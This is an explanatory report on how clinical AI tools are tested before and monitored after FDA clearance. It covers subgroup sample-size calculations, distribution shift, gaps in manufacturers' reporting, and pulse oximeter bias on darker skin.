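# Clinical AI Before and After Release: Subgroup Testing, Safety Records and Monitoring for Shift

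## How clinical AI is tested, released and watched

Clinical AI is software that uses a learned model to inform the diagnosis, triage, monitoring or treatment of patients. Developers fit a learned model to past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. Software can count as clinical AI whether or not a regulator has reviewed it. If it is legally a medical device, either alone or as part of a scanner or monitor, it is called an AI-enabled device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the sale of these devices in the United States.

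*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals and estimated that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or how their condition would change, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images.

A developer tests a tool on one set of patients, and hospitals then use it on other patients for years. Premarket testing refers to all the evidence that exists before a firm is allowed to sell the tool or first releases it. Postmarket monitoring means planned, ongoing measurement after that point, so waiting for someone to report harm does not count.

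### An image reader and a risk score

In 2018 the FDA authorised software that looks for a blocked major artery in the brain on CT angiography, a scan that shows the blood vessels. The software is on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, which Alshahrani (2026) analysed in full in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. The scanner sends its images to the software, which computes a score and messages the stroke team if the score is above a set threshold. A radiologist still reads the scan, but the tool changes how soon a specialist looks at it.

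Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, builds the Epic Sepsis Model into its record software. Sepsis is organ failure brought on by infection, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes, the model turns the information in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and a high score can trigger an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, according to Epic, 731 hospitals had the second version by August 2025. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and that customers either use them unchanged or tune them to their own past patients.

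Hospitals tend to get predictive AI and image-analysis AI from different sources. Richwine and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their health record vendor, while 73% of those using AI on images got it only from other sources. A risk score can therefore come as a feature of software the hospital already owns.

### Why a regulator may never have reviewed the risk score

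The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four conditions that such software must all meet. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a test or sensor. It must work on ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single laboratory results. It must be intended to support recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently.

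Software that analyses a scan fails the first condition, so it is always a device. Risk scores are harder to classify. The FDA treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device even when the software uses only the patient's record, because the alarm is a specific output in an emergency and leaves the clinician little time to check the reasoning. But the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to score the risk of future cardiovascular events. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA does oversee it.

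Practice has lagged behind the FDA's guidance. When the FDA issued an earlier version in 2022, MedTech Dive reported that Epic and Cerner both had sepsis tools in use without FDA clearance. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis in 2024, a product from Prenosis, and MedTech Dive noted then that hospitals were already using unreviewed ones. Others have since gone through review, including a sepsis flag from Bayesian Health, which the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists as cleared on 30 April 2026. Two hospitals may therefore use software for the same purpose when only one of the products has a premarket file at the FDA.

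### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II.

**510(k)** is the usual route for moderate-risk devices. Before marketing a new device, the manufacturer must notify the FDA and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.

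**De Novo** is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. A successful request creates a new classification, and later devices can use the original device as their predicate.

**Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The manufacturer must supply evidence, normally including clinical data, that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

To judge substantial equivalence, the FDA compares the new device's intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing with those of its predicate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that the standard does not require independent clinical evidence for every new device, and that the predicate may itself have reached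 the market without rigorous clinical testing. They warn that small added risks could accumulate over generations of devices. Manufacturers also do not have to show that patients fare better with the tool than without it. The 2018 stroke software came through De Novo, and Alshahrani counted 85 later 510(k) clearances under the classification it created, so the evidence the FDA required for that first product has affected many later clearances.

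In the latest count, from the same analysis, the list of authorised devices had 1,614 entries from September 1995 to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries. Successive versions of a product appear as separate entries, and Alshahrani counted about 1,195 distinct devices after merging them. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries and classifications for AI-related terms. It also excludes tools that bypassed review and does not show how many hospitals use each product.

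The public summaries contain little information about the testing behind these decisions. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 24% reported sensitivity, and 8.7% reported results separately for any subgroup, meaning patients who share a trait that may affect performance, such as age, sex, skin tone, disease subtype, scanner or hospital. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that stated one. Some of the missing results may be in the longer file the FDA reviews, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool cannot see them.

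### After release

Once an AI-enabled device is on sale, two kinds of public record can document problems with it, recalls and adverse event reports. A recall is a firm's correction or removal of a marketed device that breaks the law the FDA enforces. For software, a recall often means a fix, and the product stays in use. An adverse event report is a report to the FDA of a death, a serious injury or a malfunction involving a device. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file these reports (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). A malfunction is reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

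Both records depend on someone noticing that a product went wrong. Measuring performance is a separate task that many hospitals don't do. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a study of hospitals' own survey answers, reports that 58.1% of hospitals evaluated and monitored their models after implementation in 2024. Of the hospitals with such models, 70.7% had checked accuracy for all or most of them, and 56.9% had checked for bias. A hospital can also start measuring performance before launch with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live local patients but clinicians do not see its output.

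The model itself may also change. A manufacturer that alters a device generally has to make a new submission, unless the FDA has already authorised the changes in a "predetermined change control plan". The Bayesian Health clearance did not include such a plan.

### Measuring performance

A hypothetical example will serve from here on. A hospital takes 5,000 head CT scans a year, and 10% of them show a brain haemorrhage. An AI tool scores each scan and flags those with high scores for urgent reading. Suppose for now that the hospital knows the truth about every scan from a reference standard, the best available determination of whether a patient has the condition. One year might look like this:

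| Tool's score | Haemorrhage | No haemorrhage | All scans | Average predicted risk | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 450 | 225 | 675 | 80% | 67% |
| Middling | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% | 5% |
| Low | 10 | 3,515 | 3,525 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Total | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 | | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 4,275 of 4,500, or 95%.

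A clinician looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, here 450 of 675, or 67%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged scans that are free of haemorrhage, here 4,275 of 4,325, or 98.8%. This figure would be high even for a poor tool, because nine in ten scans show no haemorrhage.

All four measures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, but the area under the curve does not. It is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen scan with a haemorrhage higher than a randomly chosen scan without one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The three score bands in the table give 0.95. Vendors and researchers often use this measure, but its value can be quite different outside the developer's own test sites. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of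 its sepsis model, while Patel and colleagues pooled the independent studies and got 0.65.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. In the table, the tool is well calibrated for low and medium scores but overestimates the risk for high scores, where it predicted 540 haemorrhages and 450 occurred. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot reveal this fault. If the tool gave 99% for every flagged scan, the ranking would be the same.

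### When the patients change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it now receives. Here, *x* stands for the inputs (the image or the record) and *y* for the outcome (haemorrhage or none).

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(*x*), changes while the relation between inputs and outcome, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, the hospital might open a clinic for falls in the elderly. More of its scans would then show age-related brain shrinkage, but a given image would carry the same chance of haemorrhage as before. If the tool was always worse at detecting haemorrhage on such images, its overall sensitivity would fall even though the software had not changed.

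In label shift the share of patients with the condition, P(*y*), changes while the condition looks the same, so that P(*x* | *y*) is constant. A hospital that starts to scan patients with milder headaches could find haemorrhage in 2% of scans instead of 10%, with the haemorrhages themselves no different. Sensitivity and specificity then hold, since each of them looks only at patients with the condition or only at patients without it. Predictive values mix the two groups, and they move:

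| Share with haemorrhage | Correct flags | False flags | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | 245 | 90% | 27% |
| 10% | 450 | 225 | 90% | 67% |
| 20% | 900 | 200 | 90% | 82% |

At 2% prevalence, nearly three in four flags are false, even though the tool is as good at its task as before. Predicted risks that were accurate at 10% prevalence are now too high, so calibration worsens along with predictive value.

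The sepsis flag from Bayesian Health shows the effect in a real product. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, a digest of the FDA file, gives 79.4% agreement with the reference standard on hospital stays with sepsis and 89.5% on stays without it. Yet only 11.7% of the flags were correct, because about 3% of patients had sepsis. (The table's arithmetic would give about 19% per hospital stay; the published figure counts individual flags.)

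In practice, prevalence rarely changes alone. In a study that Patel and colleagues include, 4.2% of ordinary inpatients at the University of Michigan deteriorated, compared with 20.6% of those with COVID-19. Epic's deterioration score had an area under the curve of 0.80 in both groups. Label shift alone would leave the area unchanged in this way, but the COVID-19 patients also differed from the others in ways unrelated to prevalence. Prevalence alone does not determine predictive value, either. Wong and colleagues set the newer sepsis model to catch 60% of cases at each of four health systems. At Michigan, where 4.1% of the hospital stays they analysed involved sepsis, 13% of the flagged stays were true cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the prevalence was only 1.8%, but 20% of the flagged stays were true cases because specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan.

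Concept drift is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, used antibiotic orders as a predictor. If a hospital with such a model began giving antibiotics as a routine precaution before certain procedures, many orders would no longer indicate a suspected infection. Two identical records, one from before the change and one from after, would then carry different risks of sepsis.

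Suppose the tool's sensitivity at the hypothetical hospital falls from 90% to 80%. If it fell for all patients, the tool would miss 100 haemorrhages a year instead of 50. A fall confined to one subgroup that makes up 12% of patients would be harder to notice. That subgroup accounts for 600 scans a year and, if haemorrhage is as common there as elsewhere, 60 haemorrhages. The tool would miss 12 of them instead of 6, or one extra every two months, and the hospital's overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 88.8%.

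## Designing a subgroup test before release

A premarket test could detect a ten-point gap like this one, but only with far more subgroup patients than most tests include. Suppose the 12% subgroup is patients over 85, and the developer tested the haemorrhage tool on 300 scans, 100 of which showed a haemorrhage. About 12 of those haemorrhages would be in patients over 85. If the tool detected 11 of the 12, its measured sensitivity in the subgroup would be 92%, slightly better than its 90% overall. But a tool that really detects only 80% of haemorrhages in these patients would find at least 11 of the 12 in 27% of such tests.

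To do better, the developer has to decide, before seeing any results, which subgroups to test, how large a gap matters, and how many patients are needed to detect a gap that large.

### Naming the subgroups

Every subgroup in the test needs a reason for being there, because each one requires more patients and adds another chance of a false finding. For head CT, age is included because the brain shrinks with age, and the scanner is included because a model can learn quirks of the machines in its training data that are unrelated to disease. Skin tone has no obvious bearing on a CT scan, but it matters for a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skin.

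Traits such as race can affect a model's accuracy indirectly. If patients of different races in the training data mostly came from different hospitals, a model may learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease and then make more errors in one group. Partly for this reason, the FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends that subgroup analyses generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, the hospital, the equipment that acquired the data and, where relevant, the user's skill and the device's settings.

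Unlike the other subgroups, those defined by disease subtype can be used to measure sensitivity but not specificity. Every patient in the "small haemorrhages" subgroup has a haemorrhage, so there are no negative cases from which to calculate specificity.

The developer also has to choose which error to measure. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) propose *KAISEN*, a procedure for auditing clinical risk models in which the choice depends on who reads the score, what they do next and what harm each kind of error causes. For a sepsis alert, they give priority to missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, since each hour of delay in treatment lowers the chance of survival. By the same reasoning, sensitivity comes first for the haemorrhage tool, because a missed scan goes back into the ordinary queue. False flags are also worth checking, but the sample is again small, since about 24 of the 200 scans without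 a haemorrhage would come from patients over 85.

### Setting the gap and computing the sample

Deciding the smallest gap that matters is a clinical judgement, which is easier to make from a number of patients than from a percentage. For patients over 85 at the hypothetical hospital, a ten-point gap means six more missed haemorrhages a year and a five-point gap means three. The clinicians who will use the tool should say which of these they could accept.

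The usual statistical convention allows a 5% chance of declaring a gap when none exists. It also asks for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. To compare two groups of equal size with sensitivities *p*₁ and *p*₂, whose average is *m*, the number of positives needed in each group is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

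The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For sensitivities of 90% and 80%, the formula gives (0.990 + 0.420)² / 0.01 = 198.8, so the developer needs 199 haemorrhages in patients over 85 and another 199 in younger patients.

The number is smaller if the developer compares the subgroup with a fixed benchmark *p*₀, because only one of the two figures is then uncertain:

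*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

With a benchmark of 90% and a true sensitivity of 80%, this comes to (0.588 + 0.336)² / 0.01 = 85.4, or 86 haemorrhages. The shortcut is valid when the 90% is a requirement set on clinical grounds, but not when it is the tool's score in the same test, because that score has its own margin of error. If the tool detected 90 of 100 haemorrhages, for example, its true overall sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

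| True sensitivity in patients over 85 | Extra missed haemorrhages a year | Positives in each of two equal groups | Positives against a fixed 90% benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 686 | 316 |
| 80% | 6 | 199 | 86 |
| 70% | 12 | 62 | 24 |

Halving the sensitivity gap that a test must detect more than triples the sample it needs. Even detecting a 20-point gap, where the tool misses three haemorrhages in ten, requires more than the 12 subgroup scans with haemorrhage in the 300-scan test.

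All these figures are numbers of haemorrhages, not scans. As Roy and colleagues point out, the ability to detect a difference in sensitivity depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group, so a developer could add a thousand normal scans from patients over 85 and learn nothing more about missed haemorrhages.

### Consecutive or enriched recruitment

In consecutive recruitment, the developer takes every eligible scan in the order it arrives. The test set has the same mix of patients as the clinic, but collecting enough scans from rare groups takes a long time. Patients over 85 account for 12% of scans, and 10% of their scans show a haemorrhage, so finding 199 haemorrhages in this group takes 199 / (0.12 × 0.10), or about 16,600 scans. The hospital would need more than three years to produce that many.

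That figure is somewhat too high, because the same scans would also contain about 1,460 haemorrhages in younger patients, far more than the 199 the comparison needs. The larger comparison group partly compensates for having fewer haemorrhages in the older group. With the two groups in their natural proportions, the test needs 102 haemorrhages in patients over 85, or about 8,500 scans in all, which is 20 months of the hospital's work. Using the fixed benchmark instead reduces the total to about 7,200 scans.

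The alternative is enrichment, in which the developer deliberately collects more scans from the types of patients who are scarce. Ten hospitals of this size would see 600 haemorrhages a year in patients over 85, so four months of their archives would supply 199. The 300-scan test set is already enriched for haemorrhages, which appear in a third of its scans but only a tenth of those in the clinic.

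Raising the share of haemorrhages in the test set acts like label shift. Sensitivity and specificity hold, provided the developer samples fairly from all patients with and without the condition, but 90% of the tool's flags would be correct (90 out of 100) instead of the clinic's 67%. The developer can correct for this by putting the real prevalence into the formula

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

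Negative predictive value moves in the opposite direction, falling from 98.8% in the clinic to 95% in the test set. Calibration also needs correcting.

Enriching for a subgroup also changes the overall result. If half the haemorrhages in the test came from patients over 85, and the tool detected 80% of these and 90% of the rest, the raw sensitivity would be 85%. Weighted by the real mix of patients, it would be 88.8%.

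Sampling test cases fairly is difficult. A developer who searches old radiology reports for the word "haemorrhage" will miss the haemorrhages that the radiologist overlooked, which are probably among the hardest for the tool too. Choosing clear teaching examples also leaves out hard cases. Both methods overestimate the tool's sensitivity, and a larger sample chosen the same way narrows the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

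### Fixing the analysis in advance

A developer who sees the results before deciding where to split age groups or which scanners to group together can make a gap appear or disappear. The FDA therefore recommends in its draft that manufacturers write the protocol and statistical analysis plan before the validation study begins, even when the study uses existing data. The plan should justify the sample size, set the criteria for success, name the subgroup analyses and describe how to control false findings across several tests. The people who determine the reference standard should not see the tool's output, and the model's developers should not see the test data. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.

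Two of the FDA's statistical points matter particularly in small subgroups. The first concerns tools that reject images they rate as low quality, since those may be the difficult ones. If the tool had rejected two more haemorrhage scans from patients over 85, its sensitivity in the worst case, with both counted as misses, would fall from 11 out of 12 to 11 out of 14, or 79%. The second concerns patients who contribute several scans. Scans from one patient resemble each other, so 12 scans from six people carry less information than 12 scans from 12 people, and an analysis that ignores this will produce intervals that are too narrow.

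Developers should also limit the number of comparisons. If a tool performs equally well in every subgroup and the developer makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The exact figure will differ in practice because the comparisons are not independent, since each patient belongs to an age, a sex and a scanner subgroup. Even so, a developer who tests 20 subgroups should expect one or two gaps that another test would not reproduce.

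The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each one must pass at 0.25%, which raises the requirement from 199 positives per group to 380. Roy and colleagues use the milder Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps the audit flags. In a safety test, though, missing a real gap may do more harm than investigating a false one, and a strict correction makes real gaps harder to find. A reasonable compromise is to name two or three subgroups for a full test with enough patients, treat the rest as exploratory, and check any worrying exploratory result on new patients.

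Subgroups shrink quickly when traits are combined. If half the patients over 85 are women, then women over 85 account for 6% of scans and about six of the 100 haemorrhages in the test set. Finding 199 haemorrhages among them by consecutive recruitment would take some 33,000 scans. Finding that many on a single scanner that handles a quarter of those scans would take about 133,000. Four age bands, two sexes, five racial or ethnic groups and three makes of scanner give 120 combinations, more than the number of haemorrhages in the test set. Roy and colleagues audit 15 patient traits singly but only three intersections, all chosen in advance. Leaving out intersections altogether would be risky, because a performance gap can be largest among patients who share two traits.

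### Reporting intervals

The result for each subgroup should come with a 95% confidence interval, which shows the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The textbook method takes the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it breaks down in small groups. For 11 out of 12 it gives 76% to 107%. The Wilson interval behaves better:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

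Here *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of positives and *z* is 1.96. For 11 out of 12, the interval is 65% to 99%, so the tool may be nearly perfect in patients over 85, or it may miss a third of their haemorrhages. For specificity, 23 correct out of 24 gives 80% to 99%. If the tool had detected 159 of 199 positives, the interval for sensitivity would be 74% to 85%, and the developer could be confident that sensitivity in the subgroup is below 90%.

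Developers often report instead that they found "no significant difference" between subgroups, which means very little in a small test. Suppose the tool detects 79 of the 88 haemorrhages in younger patients. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the difference is significant only if the tool misses at least four of the 12 haemorrhages in patients over 85. If its true sensitivity in that older group is 80%, it would miss that many in about 21% of tests. In the other 79%, the developer could truthfully report no significant difference and sell the product with a ten-point gap in sensitivity.

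Roy and colleagues point out that when an audit finds nothing, there may be no disparity, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the subgroup may have been too small. The audit's output looks the same in each case. They tested this on simulated data for 16 diseases and 15 patient traits. The size of the gap for a trait correlated only moderately with how often the gap reached statistical significance (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap that the data could have detected. The simulation shows that significance depends heavily on sample size, though it cannot show how large disparities are among real patients.

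A developer who wants to claim that the tool works in patients over 85 has to turn the question around and rule out a gap. That means choosing a floor in advance, say 80%, and requiring the whole interval to lie above it. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the developer needs about 108 haemorrhages for an 80% chance of passing:

[1.96 √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 √(0.9 × 0.1)]² / 0.1² = 107.3

Under this rule, a small sample counts against the developer. With 12 positives, even a perfect score would not pass, because the Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 has a lower bound of 76%.

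### Borrowing information from other subgroups

When too few patients are available, a hierarchical model can make better use of the data. It treats the subgroups' true sensitivities as varying around a common average and pulls each subgroup's result towards that average, more strongly for smaller subgroups. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between analysing each subgroup alone and merging them all.

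In a simple version, the average sensitivity is *μ*, the true values of the subgroups have a standard deviation of *τ* around it, and the tool detects *x* of *n* positives in one subgroup. The pooled estimate is

(*x* + *kμ*) / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*τ*² − 1

With an average of 90% and a standard deviation of five points, *k* is 35. The model in effect adds 35 imaginary haemorrhages, of which the tool detected 90%. When the tool detects 11 out of 12 real haemorrhages, the estimate becomes 90%, and the 95% interval shrinks from 65–99% to about 81–97%. Getting an interval that narrow from real patients alone would take several times as many positives as the 12 in the test.

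The extra precision comes from assuming that nothing known in advance sets this subgroup apart from the others. If the tool had detected only 8 of the 12 cases (67%), the model's estimate would be 84%. That estimate is sensible if the low result was due to chance, but dangerously high if brain shrinkage really makes the tool miss more cases. With 80 of 120 detected, the estimate would be 72%, because the other subgroups have less influence on the estimate when the sample is larger. The assumption is therefore weakest for subgroups listed because of a known mechanism, and these most need data from their own patients.

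The example also treats the average and the spread as known. A full model estimates both from the test data, and a few small subgroups provide little information about the spread. If the model underestimates the spread, its estimates for every subgroup will look alike. Partial pooling is more useful for intersections, where the model can estimate the effects of age, sex and scanner from all patients and let each combination differ somewhat from the sum of those effects. Publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates lets readers see how much a reassuring estimate depends on patients outside the subgroup.

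### What manufacturers report

The public record contains little testing of this kind. Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues reviewed, only 31 (4.5%) had a summary that described the demographic make-up of the test patients. In 13 of those 31, less than a fifth of the patients were from racial or ethnic minorities. Summaries for 60 devices (8.7%) gave separate results for subgroups. Of these, 49 reported results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity, five by body mass index and one by skin tone.

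More device summaries now include subgroup results, but most still do not. The results appeared in the summaries of 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 on.

Many of the missing results would probably have been inconclusive anyway, judging by the reported sample sizes. Fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size. Among those that did, the median was 300 and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. A sample of 700, enriched like the one in the example, would contain about 28 haemorrhages in patients over 85. A sample of 300 recruited consecutively would contain three or four. Some devices can be tested with fewer patients than a haemorrhage detector, but a sample of 300 is rarely enough to support a firm statement about a subgroup of 12%.

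Windecker and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a later and larger set, the 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. In *Study*, a news report on their paper, Hayes (2025) says that 505 of the devices had a clinical performance study when they were cleared. Among those studies, 28.7% gave subgroup information by sex and 23.2% by age. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reused the data and listed 218 devices with no clinical study and 180 with no information on whether there was one. The percentages are higher than Lin's partly because they exclude these 398 devices. Of all 903 devices, 16% had subgroup information by sex.

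Windecker and colleagues worried most about whether results would carry over to other places. A device developed and validated in one country may do worse in another with different patients, and the published studies often lacked the details needed to judge this. The number of test sites is usually missing too. Lin and colleagues found it for 127 devices, which had a median of four sites. Results from four hospitals can reveal a problem at one of them, but they give only a rough idea of how much performance will vary across hundreds.

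Manufacturers can reply that the summaries leave out much of what the FDA saw, and some evidence supports this. Summaries exclude trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (Lenz, 2025), a commentary from a law firm that advises device makers, says many manufacturers of AI-enabled devices have received lengthy requests for further information during review, on the same topics the draft guidance now covers. Lin and colleagues accept that summaries may be incomplete but expect them to include most data on effectiveness and safety. They also checked the devices' instructions for use and found nothing relevant to their analysis.

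The published percentages are therefore best read as a minimum for how much subgroup testing takes place. The reply is less persuasive on sample size. A subgroup analysis from a 300-patient test has wide confidence intervals whether or not it is published, and there is no obvious reason to think that manufacturers that left sample sizes out of the summary had larger samples.

### What the FDA's draft guidance would change

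Under the FDA's draft guidance, a manufacturer would submit its subgroup analysis plan and results. The FDA also wants the label to explain performance across important subgroups, including hospitals and equipment, and all performance estimates to have confidence intervals. If the tool has several thresholds, the manufacturer should report subgroup results for each one where applicable. A manufacturer without demographic data would have to explain why the data are missing and how it controlled the resulting risk. The agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. It also warns that poor performance in a subgroup could narrow the population for which it considers a device suitable.

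The draft is less demanding about sample size. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup should include enough of those patients for a statistically powered test. Without such a claim, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers of patients" in each subgroup, so that the results have some meaning. The developer of the haemorrhage tool could thus claim 90% sensitivity overall, make no specific claim about patients over 85, and submit the result of 11 out of 12 for that group. The label would at least show an interval of 65% to 99%, from which a hospital with many elderly patients could see that it needs to do its own testing.

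The FDA's guidance was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It had been on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Its recommendations would remain nonbinding in a final version.

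## Subgroup failures that earlier testing could have found

Gaps like the one in the hypothetical haemorrhage tool have reached patients, and six cases are documented well enough to show how. Tests of pulse oximeters and a skin cancer device called DermaSensor included too few patients with darker skin before release. A score used to choose patients for extra care was built to predict a badly chosen target, so a bigger test of the same kind would not have helped. In the chest X-ray, mammogram and brain haemorrhage cases, researchers had plenty of patients to study once they thought to separate out the groups that did worse.

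### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter emits light at two wavelengths, which haemoglobin absorbs differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. The device uses a curve that the manufacturer fitted to readings from volunteers to convert the ratio of the two absorptions into the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. The choice of volunteers matters for the same reason that the choice of training patients matters for an AI model, although the oximeter itself is not AI.

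An oximeter error is dangerous when it gives a reassuring reading for a patient who is short of oxygen. In December 2020, a team at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92–96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients. The team had about 48,000 pairs of measurements, all from routine care. The intensive care records dated from 2014 and 2015, so anyone with access to them could have found the gap years earlier.

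Race is only a rough proxy for skin tone. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin colour directly with a spectrophotometer in 903 patients at 24 English intensive care units. The study tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin than in those with lighter skin.

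One extra point matters because the home scheme told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below, and a reading that should be 94% would show as 95%. When the true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements from patients with darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with lighter skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin. The patients were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home.

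The EquiOx study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco also found that pulse oximeter error varied with pigmentation. The oximeters often read too low, but the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the underestimate was smaller in patients with darker skin. The problem does not affect every oximeter. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports that 11 of 34 oximeters tested in a laboratory read higher in people with darker fingers.

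The extent of the resulting harm is less certain. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concluded that undetected low blood oxygen is likely more common in Black patients, and that patients who have it fare worse. It found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about whether its clinical effects differ by race.

Pulse oximeters have been on sale since the 1980s, and the first reports of problems on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test people with a range of skin pigmentation, including at least two darkly pigmented subjects or 15% of the pool, whichever was larger. In a study of 24 volunteers, that means four darkly pigmented subjects.

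Four people give a poor estimate of accuracy in their group, and the accuracy test pooled them with everyone else. It uses the root mean square error, which is

*A*ᵣₘₛ = √(mean of (oximeter reading − blood measurement)²)

and the 2013 limit was 3%. Suppose the error is 2% in 20 volunteers with lighter skin and 4% in the four with darker skin, with the same number of readings from each person. The pooled figure is √((20 × 2² + 4 × 4²)/24), or 2.4%. The device passes, although its error in the darker-skinned group is twice as large and over the limit.

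Many manufacturers may not have followed even this recommendation. In a study published in JAMA in December 2024, Ferryman and colleagues searched 767 public clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. At least one term appeared in 4.1% of summaries from 1996–2012, 13.8% from 2013–2015 and 25% from 2016–2024, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. Summaries can leave out testing that was done, but a mention doesn't prove much either, because many summaries only described subjects' skin as "dark" or "light".

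The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) asks for a laboratory study in which researchers lower the oxygen levels of at least 150 healthy volunteers step by step. The manufacturer would sort the volunteers into three groups on the Monk Skin Tone scale, a ten-step colour chart, with at least a quarter of them in each group, so the darkest group would have at least 38 people. The manufacturer would also measure skin colour with an instrument and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings.

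The draft also adds a requirement that average error differ by less than 3.5 percentage points between any two skin-tone groups when true oxygen saturation is 70–85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is above 85%. The manufacturer must rule out a larger gap with statistical significance.

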